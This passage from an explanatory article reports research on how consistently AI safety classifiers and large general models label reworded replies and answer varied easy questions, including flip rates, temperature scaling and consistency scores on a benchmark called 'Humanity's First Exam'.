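However, agreement between paraphrases doesn't show which label is right. ShieldGemma's smaller version became the most consistent of the six and was still wrong on about half of the BeaverTails replies. If one paraphrase in a set gets the right label and the others don't, training will usually pull its label towards the wrong one.

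Pinneri and Louizos also tested whether the training helped with kinds of rewording it had not included, using replies rewritten as Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. For confidently unsafe replies, flips became rarer in all six classifiers; in one, they fell from 85% to 27%. For confidently safe replies, flips became rarer in three classifiers and more common in the other three. Before training, between 6% and 49% of the confidently safe replies had flipped in at least one of these styles, compared with under 1% for plain paraphrases. These styles are unusual, but the results show that a low flip rate for one kind of rewording may not hold for another.

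These tests covered changes of style, not attribute swaps. Garg and colleagues' results with held-out terms give reason to doubt that agreement learned on one kind of change extends to a very different one, so a maintainer who cares about both would be better off training and testing on both.

A developer who cannot retrain has fewer options. Pinneri and Louizos tried temperature scaling, which makes a classifier less or more confident by dividing every converted score by the same number. As they explain in an appendix, this cannot move a score across the 0.5 threshold, so every label stays the same. For ShieldGemma, the flip rate among ambiguous replies fell from 50% to 3%, but only because replies moved from one confidence group to another.

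### Easy questions for current models

The safety classifiers date from 2024 and are small, with one to nine billion parameters. The largest general models of late 2026 are far more capable, and some developers use such models as classifiers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 18 of these models from leading companies answer questions that most people find easy. It measures the same kind of consistency, though in question answering rather than classification.

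Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues asked every question repeatedly and scored the answers in several ways.

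| | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once, by family | 100% |
| Right consistently across repeats and variants, by family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The top models could evidently answer questions from every family, but not every time. Even a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴), if its errors are independent.

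Several features of the exam make these models look worse than they would as ordinary text classifiers. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, whereas a sentiment or toxicity classifier reads text. Letting the models reason for longer also helped much more on text than on pictures.

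The differences between models may matter more than the best score to someone choosing a model to label comments. The 18 models included faster, cheaper ones as well as the most capable. One model was almost as likely as the leaders to get at least one answer in a family right, but it was consistently right in only 18.6% of families. A company labeling a hundred million comments a day would be tempted by the cheaper models, and a quick trial with one try per comment could easily miss such inconsistency.
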